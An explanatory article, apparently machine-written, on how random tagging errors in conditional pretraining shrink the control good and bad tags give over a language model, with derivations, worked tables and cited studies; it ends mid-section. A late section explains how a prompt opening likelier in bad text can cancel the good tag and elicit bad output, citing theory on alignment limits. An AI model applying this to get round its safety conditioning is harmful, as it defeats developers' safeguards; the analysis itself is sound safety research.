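# How random label errors weaken good and bad tags in language model training

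## Good and bad tags in training text, and how documents get the wrong one

Conditional training is a way to control what a language model writes by labelling the text it learns from. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In ordinary training, it learns to imitate everything in its corpus, including insults. In conditional training, the developer first puts a special token, called a tag or control token, before each stretch of text to mark some property of that text. The simplest version has two tags, good and bad. The model trains on the tagged text. Afterwards, the developer starts each prompt with the good tag, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed that tag in training.

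This method depends on accurate tags. A training corpus contains billions of words, so software assigns the tags, and it makes mistakes. If it tags a hateful document as good, the model learns from that document as an example of good text. With enough such mistakes, the two tags cover nearly the same mixture of documents, and choosing between them has little effect on what the model writes.

### From score to tag

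The idea is older than today's chatbots. CTRL, a model from 2019, learned from text marked with its web address or the Reddit forum it came from. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the method to good and bad text, training small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. For toxicity their procedure went like this:

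1. They split every document into sentences.
2. A scorer rated each sentence. They used Detoxify, an open-source classifier that outputs the probability that a text is toxic.
3. A threshold turned the score into a tag. Sentences on the safe side of 0.00056 got the good tag and all others got the bad one.
4. The model trained on the resulting sequence of tag, sentence, tag, sentence, with the ordinary next-token objective. A random 1% of sentences went in without a tag, which slightly helped the model's general ability.
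5. To generate text, they supplied the good tag and set the probability of both tags to zero from then on, so the model could not switch to the bad tag halfway.

Text generated this way had less than a tenth of the toxicity score of text from an ordinarily trained model. Other experiments applied the same scheme to personal information and badly formatted Python code, using scorers that counted violations per character.

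Some papers use other layouts. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) marked only the unsafe text, scattering a warning token through 5% of its positions. During generation, it discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce that token next. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two tags with a vocabulary of 844 features of the upcoming text, each of which the developer can ask the model to produce or avoid. The two-tag case is the easiest to analyse. "Document" below means any unit that receives a tag, whether a sentence, a line of code or a whole web page.

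### Why keep the bad text at all

A developer who can identify bad text could delete it, and many do. The developers of the open model *Apertus* (2025) removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages.

However, deleting bad text can make a model worse. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered a web corpus so strictly that only 22% of the documents remained. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third its size, and the damage was greatest on text about and by minority groups. Keeping some bad text may also make a model safer. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on text with a perfect safety score, attacks on it succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on the raw data. They suggest that a model with no exposure to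 unsafe text never learns how to respond to it. This is plausible, but they did not test it in isolation.

The evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data token by token, then taught the resulting model to refuse medical questions. It refused them at twice the rate of an unfiltered model. They think toxicity is a harder case, because a model trained without toxic documents still sees most of the same words in harmless ones, whereas a model trained without medical text sees very little medical vocabulary. If they are right, the case for tagging is strongest for qualities such as rudeness, which depend on how people use words.

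When a harmless page is wrongly flagged, a filter removes it from the training data, while a tagger keeps it and the model learns from it under the bad tag.

### What the model learns when every tag is right

Castillo and colleagues give a simple picture of what a tag does. Suppose a corpus mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, and call the source f. A model without tags has to guess the source from the text so far:

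p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

The second factor is the model's guess at f, and whoever writes the context controls it. A few Reddit-like sentences are enough to make the model write like a Reddit user. If the model receives f as an input, it doesn't have to guess, and only p(next token | context, f) remains.

The same reasoning holds when the tags are "good" and "bad" instead of the names of two websites. Next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its data. With enough data and capacity, the model's distribution under the good tag therefore approaches the distribution of the documents that carried that tag, P(text | good tag). If every tag is correct, this is the distribution of good documents. But the training data includes only each document's tag, not whether the document was in fact good, so the model learns how the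 tags were actually assigned, whether by rule or by accident.

The *steerability gap* measures how much control the tags give. It is the difference in some measured behaviour between text generated under the good tag and text generated under the bad tag. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 passages under each tag and finds that 2% are toxic under the good tag and 32% under the bad tag. The gap is 30 percentage points. The bad-tag rate is well below 100% because a bad document can contain one slur in a page of ordinary talk. If tagging errors moved the rates to 5% and 26%, the gap would shrink to 21 points.

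### Counting the mistakes

A document's *true label* is the class it belongs to by the developer's standard, which may differ from its tag. The *base rate*, π, is the share of documents whose true label is bad. The *flip rate*, ε, is the probability that a document receives the tag opposite to its true label. The *contamination rate*, η, is the share of documents under a given tag that truly belong to the other class. Each tag has its own contamination rate, η_g for good and η_b for bad.

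Flip rates and contamination rates are easy to confuse, and they can be far apart. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a toxicity classifier on comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 comments that human raters had scored. They built it for content moderation, but its output could serve as tags:

| | Tagged good | Tagged bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 3,566 | 118 | 3,684 |
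| Truly bad | 120 | 196 | 316 |
| Total | 3,686 | 314 | 4,000 |

The base rate of bad comments is 316 in 4,000, or 7.9%. The classifier got 238 comments wrong, an overall flip rate of 6%. Under the good tag, 120 of 3,686 comments are really bad, so η_g is 3.3%. Under the bad tag, 118 of 314 are really good, so η_b is 37.6%, and more than a third of what a model would learn as "bad" from these tags is harmless. Because the base rate is low, even a small fraction of the good comments, wrongly flagged, makes up a large share of the comments tagged bad.

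Base rates in web text can be lower still. Welbl and colleagues cite toxic shares of 0.6% for C4, a common web corpus, and 4.3% for the corpus behind GPT-2. Both figures are the shares that a classifier flagged, so they are only a proxy for π.

### Wrong by which standard

Whether a tag is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. Korbak and colleagues tagged each sentence by whether its Detoxify toxicity score was above or below 0.00056, so by that standard their tags contain no errors. Some are wrong if the standard is whether a reasonable reader would find the sentence toxic. A sentence that Detoxify rates 99.9% likely to be harmless has a toxicity score of 0.001, so it gets the bad tag, and most readers would call that a mistake. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of online conversation, used a threshold of 0.6 for the same classifier, about a thousand times higher. Any sentence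 that scores between the two thresholds counts as bad in the first project but acceptable in the second.

Human judgement is the natural standard for checking tags, but it varies too. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two students review 500 web sentences, many of which automatic filters had flagged. The students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged material. That figure is not a false-alarm rate for toxicity, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and they asked whether to remove each text, not whether it was toxic. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their judgements. Their agreement after correcting for chance was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

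Sometimes the "ground truth" labels themselves come from a model. Maini and colleagues evaluated their safety classifiers against scores from GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model. Rathi and Radford derived their reference labels from the internal activity of one language model. A second model described the patterns in that activity and a third sorted the descriptions. They call the resulting labels "noisy in systematic ways". An error rate computed against labels like these measures how often two systems disagree. It may still be useful, but the reference system's mistakes affect it.

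Even the choice of scorer partly determines which text counts as bad. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of harm filters, found that one word list mostly caught pornography while another caught racist and misogynist terms, and it warns that choosing a classifier may also mean choosing which kind of harm to filter. A developer has to define "bad" before they can calculate a flip rate.

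The same goes for the steerability gap. Korbak and colleagues scored their models' output with the scorers that had assigned the tags. That is a fair test of whether the model learned the tagging rule, but it can't show where the rule was wrong, because the scorers misjudge the same kinds of text in the training data and in the output. The distortion can be large. After Welbl and colleagues applied their strongest measures against toxicity, an automatic scorer still rated some outputs as highly toxic, but human raters judged most of these harmless.

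### Three kinds of error

Researchers classify label errors by what they depend on. *Uniform* errors affect every document with the same probability. A bug that swaps the tags on a random 2% of files would produce them. *Class-dependent* errors affect one class more often than the other, but at random within each class. For example, an annotator who marks a random fifth of the documents as good without reading them would give the wrong tag to a fifth of the bad documents and none of the good ones.

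*Text-dependent* errors follow the content of the document. The mistakes that Dhara and Sheth describe are of this kind. Their classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others, so the two classes certainly fared differently, but the mistakes within each class were not random. The false alarms were political or emotional comments with a trigger word in them. The misses were indirect, such as rhetorical digs that never use an insult. Several other sources report the same pattern:

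- One of the small language models that Maini and colleagues tried as scorers gave a student's robotic sunglasses 4 out of 5 for danger, citing self-harm and radiation. Another flagged Christmas worksheets for kindergarten as "illegal activity".
- Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, Stranisci and colleagues found that a list of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.
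- The classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Detoxify among them, read each comment without the one it replies to. "Yes, all of them" is harmless after one question and vile after another, and such a classifier has to give it the same score both times.

The simplest calculation of the effect of tag errors assumes uniform errors, or *uniform mistagging*, because a single number, ε, then describes them completely and the wrongly tagged documents are a fair sample of their class. Real classifiers mostly make text-dependent errors, so the bad text they tag as good is disproportionately subtle.

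The effect of how label errors are distributed is clearer for image classifiers than for tagged language models. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) corrupted 35% of the labels in a set of clothing pictures, in several ways, and tested the trained networks on clean labels. Accuracy was 89% after uniform errors and 76% after errors concentrated on the pictures that most resembled another class. Extra training data steadily reduced the damage from uniform errors but did almost nothing for the damage from concentrated ones. The ranking reversed when the networks were tested on held-out labels with the same corruption as their training labels. The network trained on concentrated errors then scored 83% and the one trained on uniform errors scored 58%, because the first had learned to reproduce the labeller's mistakes.

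## How to calculate the loss of control from an error rate

When tagging errors don't depend on the content of documents, the flip rate and the base rate of bad documents are enough to calculate how much control is lost. With a flip rate of 5%, a model keeps 90% of its steerability gap if half the corpus is bad, but only 16% if one document in a hundred is bad.

### Each tag as a mixture

Write P_good for the distribution of text in truly good documents and P_bad for the distribution in truly bad ones. Under the good tag, a well-trained model writes like the documents that carried the good tag. A share η_g of those documents are truly bad, so

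P(text | good tag) = (1 − η_g) × P(text | truly good, tagged good) + η_g × P(text | truly bad, tagged good)

This holds for any pattern of errors, because it only splits the documents under the tag into two groups. The next step needs an assumption. If the tagger's mistakes have nothing to do with content, then the bad documents that ended up under the good tag are a random sample of all bad documents, and their text follows P_bad. The good documents under the good tag are likewise a random sample of all good documents. With the same reasoning for the bad tag, the two distributions become:

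- under the good tag: (1 − η_g) P_good + η_g P_bad
- under the bad tag: η_b P_good + (1 − η_b) P_bad

The assumption is a little weaker than uniform mistagging, because it also allows class-dependent errors.

Researchers who build image generators have also concluded that a model learns the mistakes in its labels. *Label-Noise Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kaneko, Ushiku and Harada, 2018) studies generators trained against a second network, which is trained to tell their images from real ones. At its optimum, an ordinary generator of this kind reproduces the images that go with each noisy label, including the mislabeled ones. *DELTA* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. Fitting the noisy labels directly would make these models produce images of mixed classes. Both papers assume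 that the label an image receives depends only on its true class.

### Subtracting one mixture from the other

The steerability gap compares text under the two tags, so the next step is to subtract. P_good has weight 1 − η_g under the good tag and η_b under the bad tag, a difference of 1 − η_g − η_b. P_bad has weights η_g and 1 − η_b, which differ by the same amount with a minus sign. Hence

P(text | good tag) − P(text | bad tag) = (1 − η_g − η_b) × (P_good − P_bad)

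The factor 1 − η_g − η_b is the *retained share*. It scales the gap between the two tags in the average of anything a developer can measure on a text, such as toxicity or length, because the average over a mixture is the weighted average of its parts. In the earlier example, perfect tags gave toxic passages 2% of the time under the good tag and 32% under the bad one. Suppose 10% of the documents under the good tag are really bad and 20% of those under the bad tag are really good. The good-tag rate becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5%, and the bad-tag rate becomes 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 32 = 26%. The gap falls from 30 points to 21, which matches the retained share of 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

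The retained share of control is also the difference between the proportions of truly bad documents under the two tags. Truly bad documents make up 1 − η_b of those tagged bad and η_g of those tagged good, so the retained share is 1 − η_b − η_g.

The *total variation distance* between the two distributions shrinks by the same factor. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If an ideal reader sees one passage, equally likely to come from either tag, the reader can identify the tag with probability (1 + distance)/2. If good and bad text are 0.8 apart, the reader is right 90% of the time when the tags are perfect. With a retained share of 0.16, the distance falls to 0.13 and the reader is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

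Label errors don't reduce ratios by the same share as differences. In the toxicity example, text under the bad tag was 16 times as likely to be toxic as text under the good tag when the tags were perfect, and 5.2 times as likely when they were noisy. The ratio fell by two-thirds, while the difference fell by 30%. A result reported as a ratio, such as "a tenth as toxic", therefore can't be multiplied by the retained share.

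If η_g and η_b add up to 1, both tags cover the same mixture, so choosing between them has no effect. If the sum is above 1, the good tag would produce the worse text. With more than two tags, a matrix of error rates replaces the single factor.

### From flip rate to contamination rate

A developer who checks a sample of tags usually learns the flip rate, while the retained share depends on contamination rates. Bayes' rule converts one into the other. Let q be the share of the corpus tagged bad. It consists of the bad documents that the tagger got right and the good ones it got wrong:

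q = π(1 − ε) + (1 − π)ε

Dividing the wrongly tagged documents under each tag by everything under that tag gives

η_b = (1 − π)ε / q  and  η_g = πε / (1 − q)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) gives more general versions of these formulas, with a separate flip rate for each class.

The retained share follows by substitution. Since 1 − η_b = π(1 − ε)/q, it equals π(1 − ε)/q − πε/(1 − q). Over a common denominator that is π(1 − ε − q) / (q(1 − q)). Inserting the definition of q turns 1 − ε − q into (1 − 2ε)(1 − π), and so

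retained share = (1 − 2ε) × π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))

In a balanced corpus, π and q are both one half, so the fraction equals 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − 2ε. When bad documents are rare, errors raise q, the share tagged bad, towards one half. That makes q(1 − q) larger than π(1 − π), so the fraction drops below 1 and the loss of control grows.

| Base rate π | Flip rate ε | Share tagged bad, q | Bad text under good tag, η_g | Good text under bad tag, η_b | Retained share |
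|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 1% | 1% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1% | 10.8% | 0.11% | 8.3% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 5% | 14% | 0.58% | 32% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 20% | 26% | 2.7% | 69% | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.001% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 5% | 5.9% | 0.05% | 84% | 0.16 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.6% | 0.25% | 96% | 0.04 |

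When the flip rate equals the base rate, exactly half the text under the bad tag is good. To keep 90% of the gap in a corpus that is 1% bad, a tagger can mislabel only one document in a thousand. Web corpora can have base rates in this range. If the toxic shares that Welbl and colleagues cite were the true base rates, a 5% flip rate would leave a retained share of 0.10 for C4 (0.6% toxic) and 0.46 for the corpus behind GPT-2 (4.3% toxic).

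When the two classes have different flip rates, 1 minus the sum of the two rates replaces 1 − 2ε. Keeping the rates separate matters because a single overall error rate can get the retained share about right and still understate how much bad text is tagged good. The comment classifier that Dhara and Sheth tested had flip rates of 38% for toxic comments and 3.2% for the rest. The contamination rates computed from its actual counts give a retained share of 0.59, and the uniform formula, using only the overall error rate of 6%, gives 0.57. But the uniform formula also predicts that 0.5% of the comments tagged good are really bad, while the true figure is 3.3%, about six times as high.

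### Most of the damage falls on the bad tag

In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 documents, 1,000 are bad. A tagger that gets 5% of each class wrong puts 50 bad documents under the good tag and 4,950 good documents under the bad tag. The bad tag then covers 5,900 documents, and 84% of them are good. The good tag covers 94,100 documents, of which 50, or 0.05%, are bad. That is about a nineteenth of the 1% rate in the whole corpus.

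So the gap in this corpus is narrow because the text under the bad tag has become much better, while the text under the good tag has hardly changed. With the toxicity rates used above (2% for good documents and 32% for bad ones), the model's output would be toxic 2.02% of the time under the good tag and 6.8% under the bad tag, a gap of less than 5 points. In a balanced corpus with the same 5% flip rate, the rates would be 3.5% and 30.5%, so the gap would be much wider, at 27 points, even though the output under the good tag would be more toxic.

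Output can therefore be safe even when the gap is narrow. For a developer who only generates text under the good tag, the natural comparison is with a model trained without tags, which would produce toxic output 2.3% of the time if trained on the 1% corpus and 17% if trained on the balanced one. Perfect tags would lower both figures to 2%. The noisy tags achieve 95% of that reduction in the first corpus and 90% in the second.

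When bad text is rare, false alarms narrow the gap, while misses barely change it but let bad text in under the good tag. Suppose the tagger catches every bad document in the 1% corpus but flags 5% of the good ones. The good tag is clean, but the retained share is only 0.17. If the tagger instead flags no good documents but misses 5% of the bad ones, the retained share is above 0.999, and all the contamination is under the good tag. A developer who measures only the gap would therefore put all their effort into reducing false alarms.

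The dilution of the bad tag matters more for methods that use the tag directly, for example by generating harmful examples to train a filter, than for methods that rank texts. Menon and colleagues prove that when errors don't depend on a text's content, a text that is more likely than another to be truly bad is also more likely to carry the noisy bad label. Maini and colleagues' method relies on such a ranking to discard the continuations most likely to lead to a warning token. In principle, random errors would not change which continuations it discards, although they make the differences between candidates smaller and so harder for a real model to learn.

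### The same algebra in older fields

None of this algebra is new. It comes from research on classifiers, and epidemiologists have their own version.

Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation*, trace the study of randomly flipped labels to Angluin and Laird (1988), who used a single flip rate for both classes. Later researchers let the rate differ between classes, a model called *class-conditional noise*. Its defining assumption, also used above, is that given the true label, the observed label doesn't depend on the item.

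A second tradition starts from contamination rates. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, write the two observed classes as the same pair of mixtures and call them contamination models. Their motivating problem was identifying nuclear material with neutron detectors, which also respond to gamma rays. The fission that produces neutrons also produces gamma rays, so nobody can collect a pure sample of neutron pulses to train a classifier on. A sample labelled "gamma" can be nearly pure, while up to about half of a sample labelled "neutron" may be gamma rays. Contamination is lopsided in the same way in a corpus where bad text is rare.

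Blanchard and colleagues require the two contamination rates to add up to less than 1, which they describe as a majority of labels being correct on average. One rate can be close to 1 if the other is small enough. The 1% corpus above meets the condition, with rates of 84% and 0.05%. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) uses the same model and defines the contamination rates the same way.

Menon and colleagues show that the factor 1 − η_g − η_b also applies to a classifier's *balanced error*, the average of its error rates on the two classes. Random guessing gives a balanced error of one half, and measuring on noisy labels multiplies any advantage over guessing by this factor.

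The result most similar to the retained share comes from research on fairness. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) consider a developer who wants a model to treat two groups alike but has unreliable records of who belongs to which, perhaps because survey respondents hid their identity. They prove that the difference between the groups' average outcomes, measured with the unreliable records, is the true difference times 1 minus the sum of the two contamination rates. They therefore tighten the limit on the measured difference by the same factor. If the developer will accept a true difference of 10 points and the factor is 0.7, the measured difference must stay below 7. Their theorem also describes the steerability gap if the two groups are two tags and the outcome is toxicity.

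Epidemiologists face this problem when they compare people who were exposed to a hazard with people who were not, because exposure records contain errors. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* defines these errors as *non-differential* if the proportion of people misclassified does not depend on whether they have the disease. Exposure corresponds to the true label, the exposure record to the tag, and disease to the measured behaviour. Non-differential errors usually bias the comparison towards finding no effect.

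*Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* gives a worked example that can be used to check the formula. A hazard raises the risk of lung cancer by 50%, and 20% of workers are exposed to it. The records are correct for 80% of exposed workers and 80% of unexposed ones. According to the article, a study would observe an increase in risk of about 20%. With π and ε both at 20%, q is 32% and the retained share is 0.6 × 0.16 / (0.32 × 0.68) = 0.44. If the truly unexposed workers' risk is set to 1, the difference in risk falls from 0.5 to 0.22. The group recorded as exposed has a risk of 1.25, and the group recorded as unexposed has a risk of 1.03 because it includes some exposed workers. The study would therefore report an increase of 21%.

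The formula for q is also familiar in medicine. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* uses it to calculate how common a disease will appear from diagnostic codes. In its example, 10% of patients have the disease, and the test detects 70% of them and correctly clears 90% of everyone else. The formula gives an apparent rate of 16%, and more than half of the patients who test positive are healthy. The difference between false alarms and misses also matters in medicine. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, a study of errors in measuring how well vaccines work, finds that wrongly recording people as vaccinated matters most when few people are vaccinated.

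The epidemiology paper *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains that the same errors exaggerate an effect when researchers compare the averages of entire populations, and comparing whole corpora carries the same risk. Suppose one corpus is 1% bad and another is 11% bad. A tagger with a 5% flip rate would mark 5.9% of the first and 14.9% of the second as bad, a difference of 9 points when the true difference is 10. Anyone who trained a model without tags on each corpus and divided the difference in toxicity by the difference in tagged rates would overstate the effect of each point of bad text by a ninth.

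### When mistakes follow the text

All these derivations require errors that don't depend on the content being labelled, and the papers generally state this. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018), for example, excludes errors that depend on the item. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) is devoted to that harder case. Real taggers mostly make mistakes that depend on the text, so it helps to see how far off the formula can be.

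A hypothetical example can reuse the counts from Dhara and Sheth's classifier and assume that truly good comments lead to toxic output 2% of the time and truly bad ones 32%. If the errors were random within each class, the gap would be 59% of 30 points, or about 18. If the wrongly tagged comments are instead borderline, and lead to toxic output 10% of the time whether they are good or bad, the correctly tagged comments are more extreme than their class average. The rates are then 2.0% under the good tag and 32.1% under the bad tag, so the measured gap is still 30 points even though the contamination rates are the same as before.

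The formula can also understate the loss. If the missed comments are the worst of the bad ones, at 60%, and the wrongly flagged comments are entirely harmless, the gap is only 5 points. So the retained share isn't a bound when errors depend on the text. A classifier that works from the wording is more likely to mislabel borderline comments, and the formula then overstates the loss on any measure of obvious toxicity, though subtle insults remain under the good tag.

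### How much a noisy tag helps the model predict

The mixtures describe a model that has learned all it can from its data. Whether training produces such a model depends partly on how useful the tag is for predicting text, because next-token prediction trains a model to use the tag only if it improves those predictions.

*Mutual information* measures this usefulness. It is the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits or in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Castillo and colleagues prove that it sets the model's incentive to read a control signal. For a stretch of L tokens, the lowest loss that a model can reach while ignoring the signal is higher than the lowest loss it can reach by using it, and the difference is

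I(text; signal | context) / L nats per token

The only way to recover that amount is to read the signal. If the preceding text makes the signal obvious, the amount is zero.

Tagging errors reduce it. When errors ignore content, the text affects the tag only through the true label, so information passes from text to true label to tag and some is lost on the way. Engineers call a link that flips each bit with a fixed probability a binary symmetric channel, and the step from true label to tag is one. The *strong data-processing inequality* limits how much information can get through such a channel. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, who credit the result to Ahlswede and Gács, give a factor of (1 − 2ε)². For tags, this means

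I(text; tag) ≤ (1 − 2ε)² × I(text; true label)

A flip rate of 5% leaves at most 81% of the information, and a flip rate of 20% leaves at most 36%. This limit holds for every context, so it also applies to the incentive in Castillo and colleagues' formula when the signal is a single good or bad tag. The same factor does not apply to their own model, because that model reads many features at once.

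The bound covers every base rate, and when bad text is rare the actual loss is larger. Two extreme cases are easy to calculate. In one, the text fully reveals its true class, and the information left is H(q) − H(ε) out of H(π), where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with the given probability. In the other, the text gives only a faint hint of its class, and the share left is (1 − 2ε) times the retained share. For a 5% flip rate:

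| Base rate | Upper bound | Text fully reveals its class | Text gives a faint hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 71% | 81% |
| 10% | 81% | 64% | 61% |
| 1% | 81% | 46% | 14% |

The faint-hint column is closer to what happens at the start of a document, where a few words are rarely enough to tell whether the whole is good or bad. Its entries are the squared correlation between the true label and the tag. *A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs* (2026) explains that these differ from the general bound because the squared correlation describes only small departures from the average, while the bound must also hold for large ones.

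Even without label errors, a tag carries little information. In a balanced corpus, a perfect tag carries at most 1 bit, which is 0.028 nats per token over a 25-token sentence. In a corpus that is 1% bad, it carries at most 0.08 bits, or 0.002 nats per token. A 5% flip rate cuts this to 0.001 nats per token.

Castillo and colleagues increased the incentive by splicing together segments of different documents in their training data. This made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next, and so made the control signal relatively more useful. In a comparison of earlier 400-million-parameter models, splicing increased steering at maximum strength by 12.2% with no loss of fluency. This fits the idea that a more informative signal gives more control, although they changed the predictability of the text and did not add errors to the signal.

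Theory about classifiers suggests how a weaker signal affects learning when data is limited. In Van Rooyen and Williamson's worst-case lower bound, uniform label errors have the same effect as reducing the number of examples to a fraction 1 − 2ε. More data still helps at the same rate, but from a worse starting point. In Menon and colleagues' upper bound for balanced error, the penalty is 1 divided by the retained share. With a 5% flip rate, that is 1.1 for a balanced corpus and 6.2 for a corpus that is 1% bad. Neither result is about language models, but if something similar holds for them, a model with too little training would show a smaller gap than the retained share predicts, because it would not yet have learned the difference that the noisy tags still contain.

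## What the model writes under a tag that is sometimes wrong

If 2% of the documents under the good tag are really bad, a model that has learned the tag well writes about 98 clean passages and two typical bad ones in every hundred, rather than making every passage slightly bad. This is because the mixture formula in the last section combines two distributions over whole documents, so sampling from it is like picking a random document from those tagged good.

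An average toxicity score can hide occasional abusive passages. Suppose every passage from one model scores 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 98 of every 100 passages from another model score 0 and the other two score 1. Both models average 0.02, but only the second writes abusive passages.

### The chance of at least one bad text

If a share η_g of passages are bad, the chance of at least one bad passage in n independent samples is

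1 − (1 − η_g)^n

With 2% contamination and 25 samples, that is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. With 100 samples it is 87%.

Korbak and colleagues measured an average toxicity score of 0.0011 with tags and 0.0141 without them. To check whether the low average hid a few very toxic samples, they also estimated the highest score to expect among 25 samples. Tagging reduced that score by roughly as much as it reduced the average, so the low average did not hide such samples, at least by their scorer's standard.

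Lower contamination is harder to detect. In the earlier example of a corpus that is 1% bad, a 5% flip rate meant that 0.053% of the documents tagged good were bad. If an ideal model trained on that corpus wrote 1,000 passages under the good tag, there would be a 59% chance that none were bad. A million passages would include about 530 bad ones.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study this mismatch between small tests and large deployments in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their version of the formula gives each query its own probability p of producing a bad output, so the chance of at least one bad output becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They found that many queries that looked safe had a small probability of producing harmful text, and that the riskiest few often accounted for much of the total risk. They used the highest probabilities in a sample of 900 queries to forecast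 the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A noisy tag should also make the risk uneven, because the chance of a bad text depends heavily on how the text begins.

### How an opening can override the tag

A language model writes one token at a time and doesn't settle on a class of document in advance. At each step, the ideal model weighs how likely it is that the text so far belongs to a bad document. The tag sets the starting odds (the probability of bad divided by the probability of good), and Bayes' rule updates them:

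odds of bad, given tag and text = odds of bad, given tag × P_bad(text so far) / P_good(text so far)

In the 1% corpus, the good tag covers 50 bad documents and 94,050 good ones, so the odds that a document with this tag is bad start at 0.00053. If a user supplies an opening that is 1,000 times more likely in bad documents than in good ones, the odds rise to 0.53, which is a 35% probability that the model continues as a bad document would. With perfect tags, the odds start at zero and remain zero whatever opening the user supplies.

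This is the equation of Castillo and colleagues for a model that has to guess the source of its text, with a tag added:

p(next token | context, tag) = Σ_class p(next token | context, class) × p(class | context, tag)

A tag that is sometimes wrong changes the last factor but doesn't fix it at 0 or 1 as a perfect tag would, so whoever writes the context can reverse the change.

Odds also make it easy to compare the strength of the tag with the strength of the context. With a flip rate of ε, the good tag divides the odds of bad text by (1 − ε)/ε, and the bad tag multiplies them by the same number. For a 5% flip rate the number is 19. An opening that is 19 times likelier in bad text therefore cancels the good tag exactly, leaving the model as likely to write something bad as an untagged model with no prompt. A flip rate of 1% raises the number to 99, and a flip rate of 0.1% raises it to 999.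 The table gives the probability of a bad continuation for the 1% corpus with a 5% flip rate:

| How many times likelier the opening is in bad text | Good tag | No tag | Bad tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no opening) | 0.05% | 1% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9% | 66% |
| 100 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 91% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 99% | 99.9% |

The difference between the two tags grows and then shrinks as the opening becomes more typical of bad text. It is 16 points with no opening, 90 points when the opening is 100 times likelier in bad text than in good text, and 16 points again when it is 10,000 times likelier. The retained share therefore describes only unprompted text, and a gap measured there doesn't predict the gap after a prompt.

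When the two classes have different flip rates, the strength of the good tag is the share of good documents tagged good, divided by the share of bad documents tagged good. For Dhara and Sheth's comment classifier, that is 96.8% divided by 38%, or about 2.5. If errors were random within each class, an opening about 2.5 times as likely in toxic comments as in good ones would cancel a good tag from this classifier. Eliminating its false alarms (good comments tagged bad) would hardly change this ratio, but halving its misses (toxic comments tagged good) would double it.

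A few words can cancel a good tag. If each token of an opening is 1.5 times more likely in bad text than in good text, eight tokens cancel a good tag with a 5% flip rate, and 17 make the opening almost 1,000 times more likely in bad text. Halving the flip rate adds less than two to the number of tokens needed to cancel the tag, because the evidence multiplies with each token.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a general result of this kind in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component, where the bad one may have a very small weight. If the two are distinct enough, some prompt will make the whole model act like the bad component. The length of prompt required grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by that component's weight, and the more distinct the component is, the shorter the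 prompt can be. In their analysis, a benign preamble increases the required length by an amount roughly proportional to the preamble's own length.

The model also conditions on what it has already written. Under the good tag with no prompt, the ideal model starts with a 0.053% probability of writing a bad document. In most samples, the first few words lower this probability towards zero. In about one sample in 1,900, they raise it instead, each bad phrase makes the next more likely, and the whole document is bad. A model that writes one token at a time can therefore produce a mixture of documents that are good throughout and documents that are bad throughout.

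### Evidence that models weigh text this way

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed that language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt because they infer a hidden property of a document from its text. They argued that documents stay on one subject over long stretches, so a model trained to predict them has to infer what each document is about. The networks they trained on a small synthetic corpus, built as a mixture of sources, learned from examples in the prompt.

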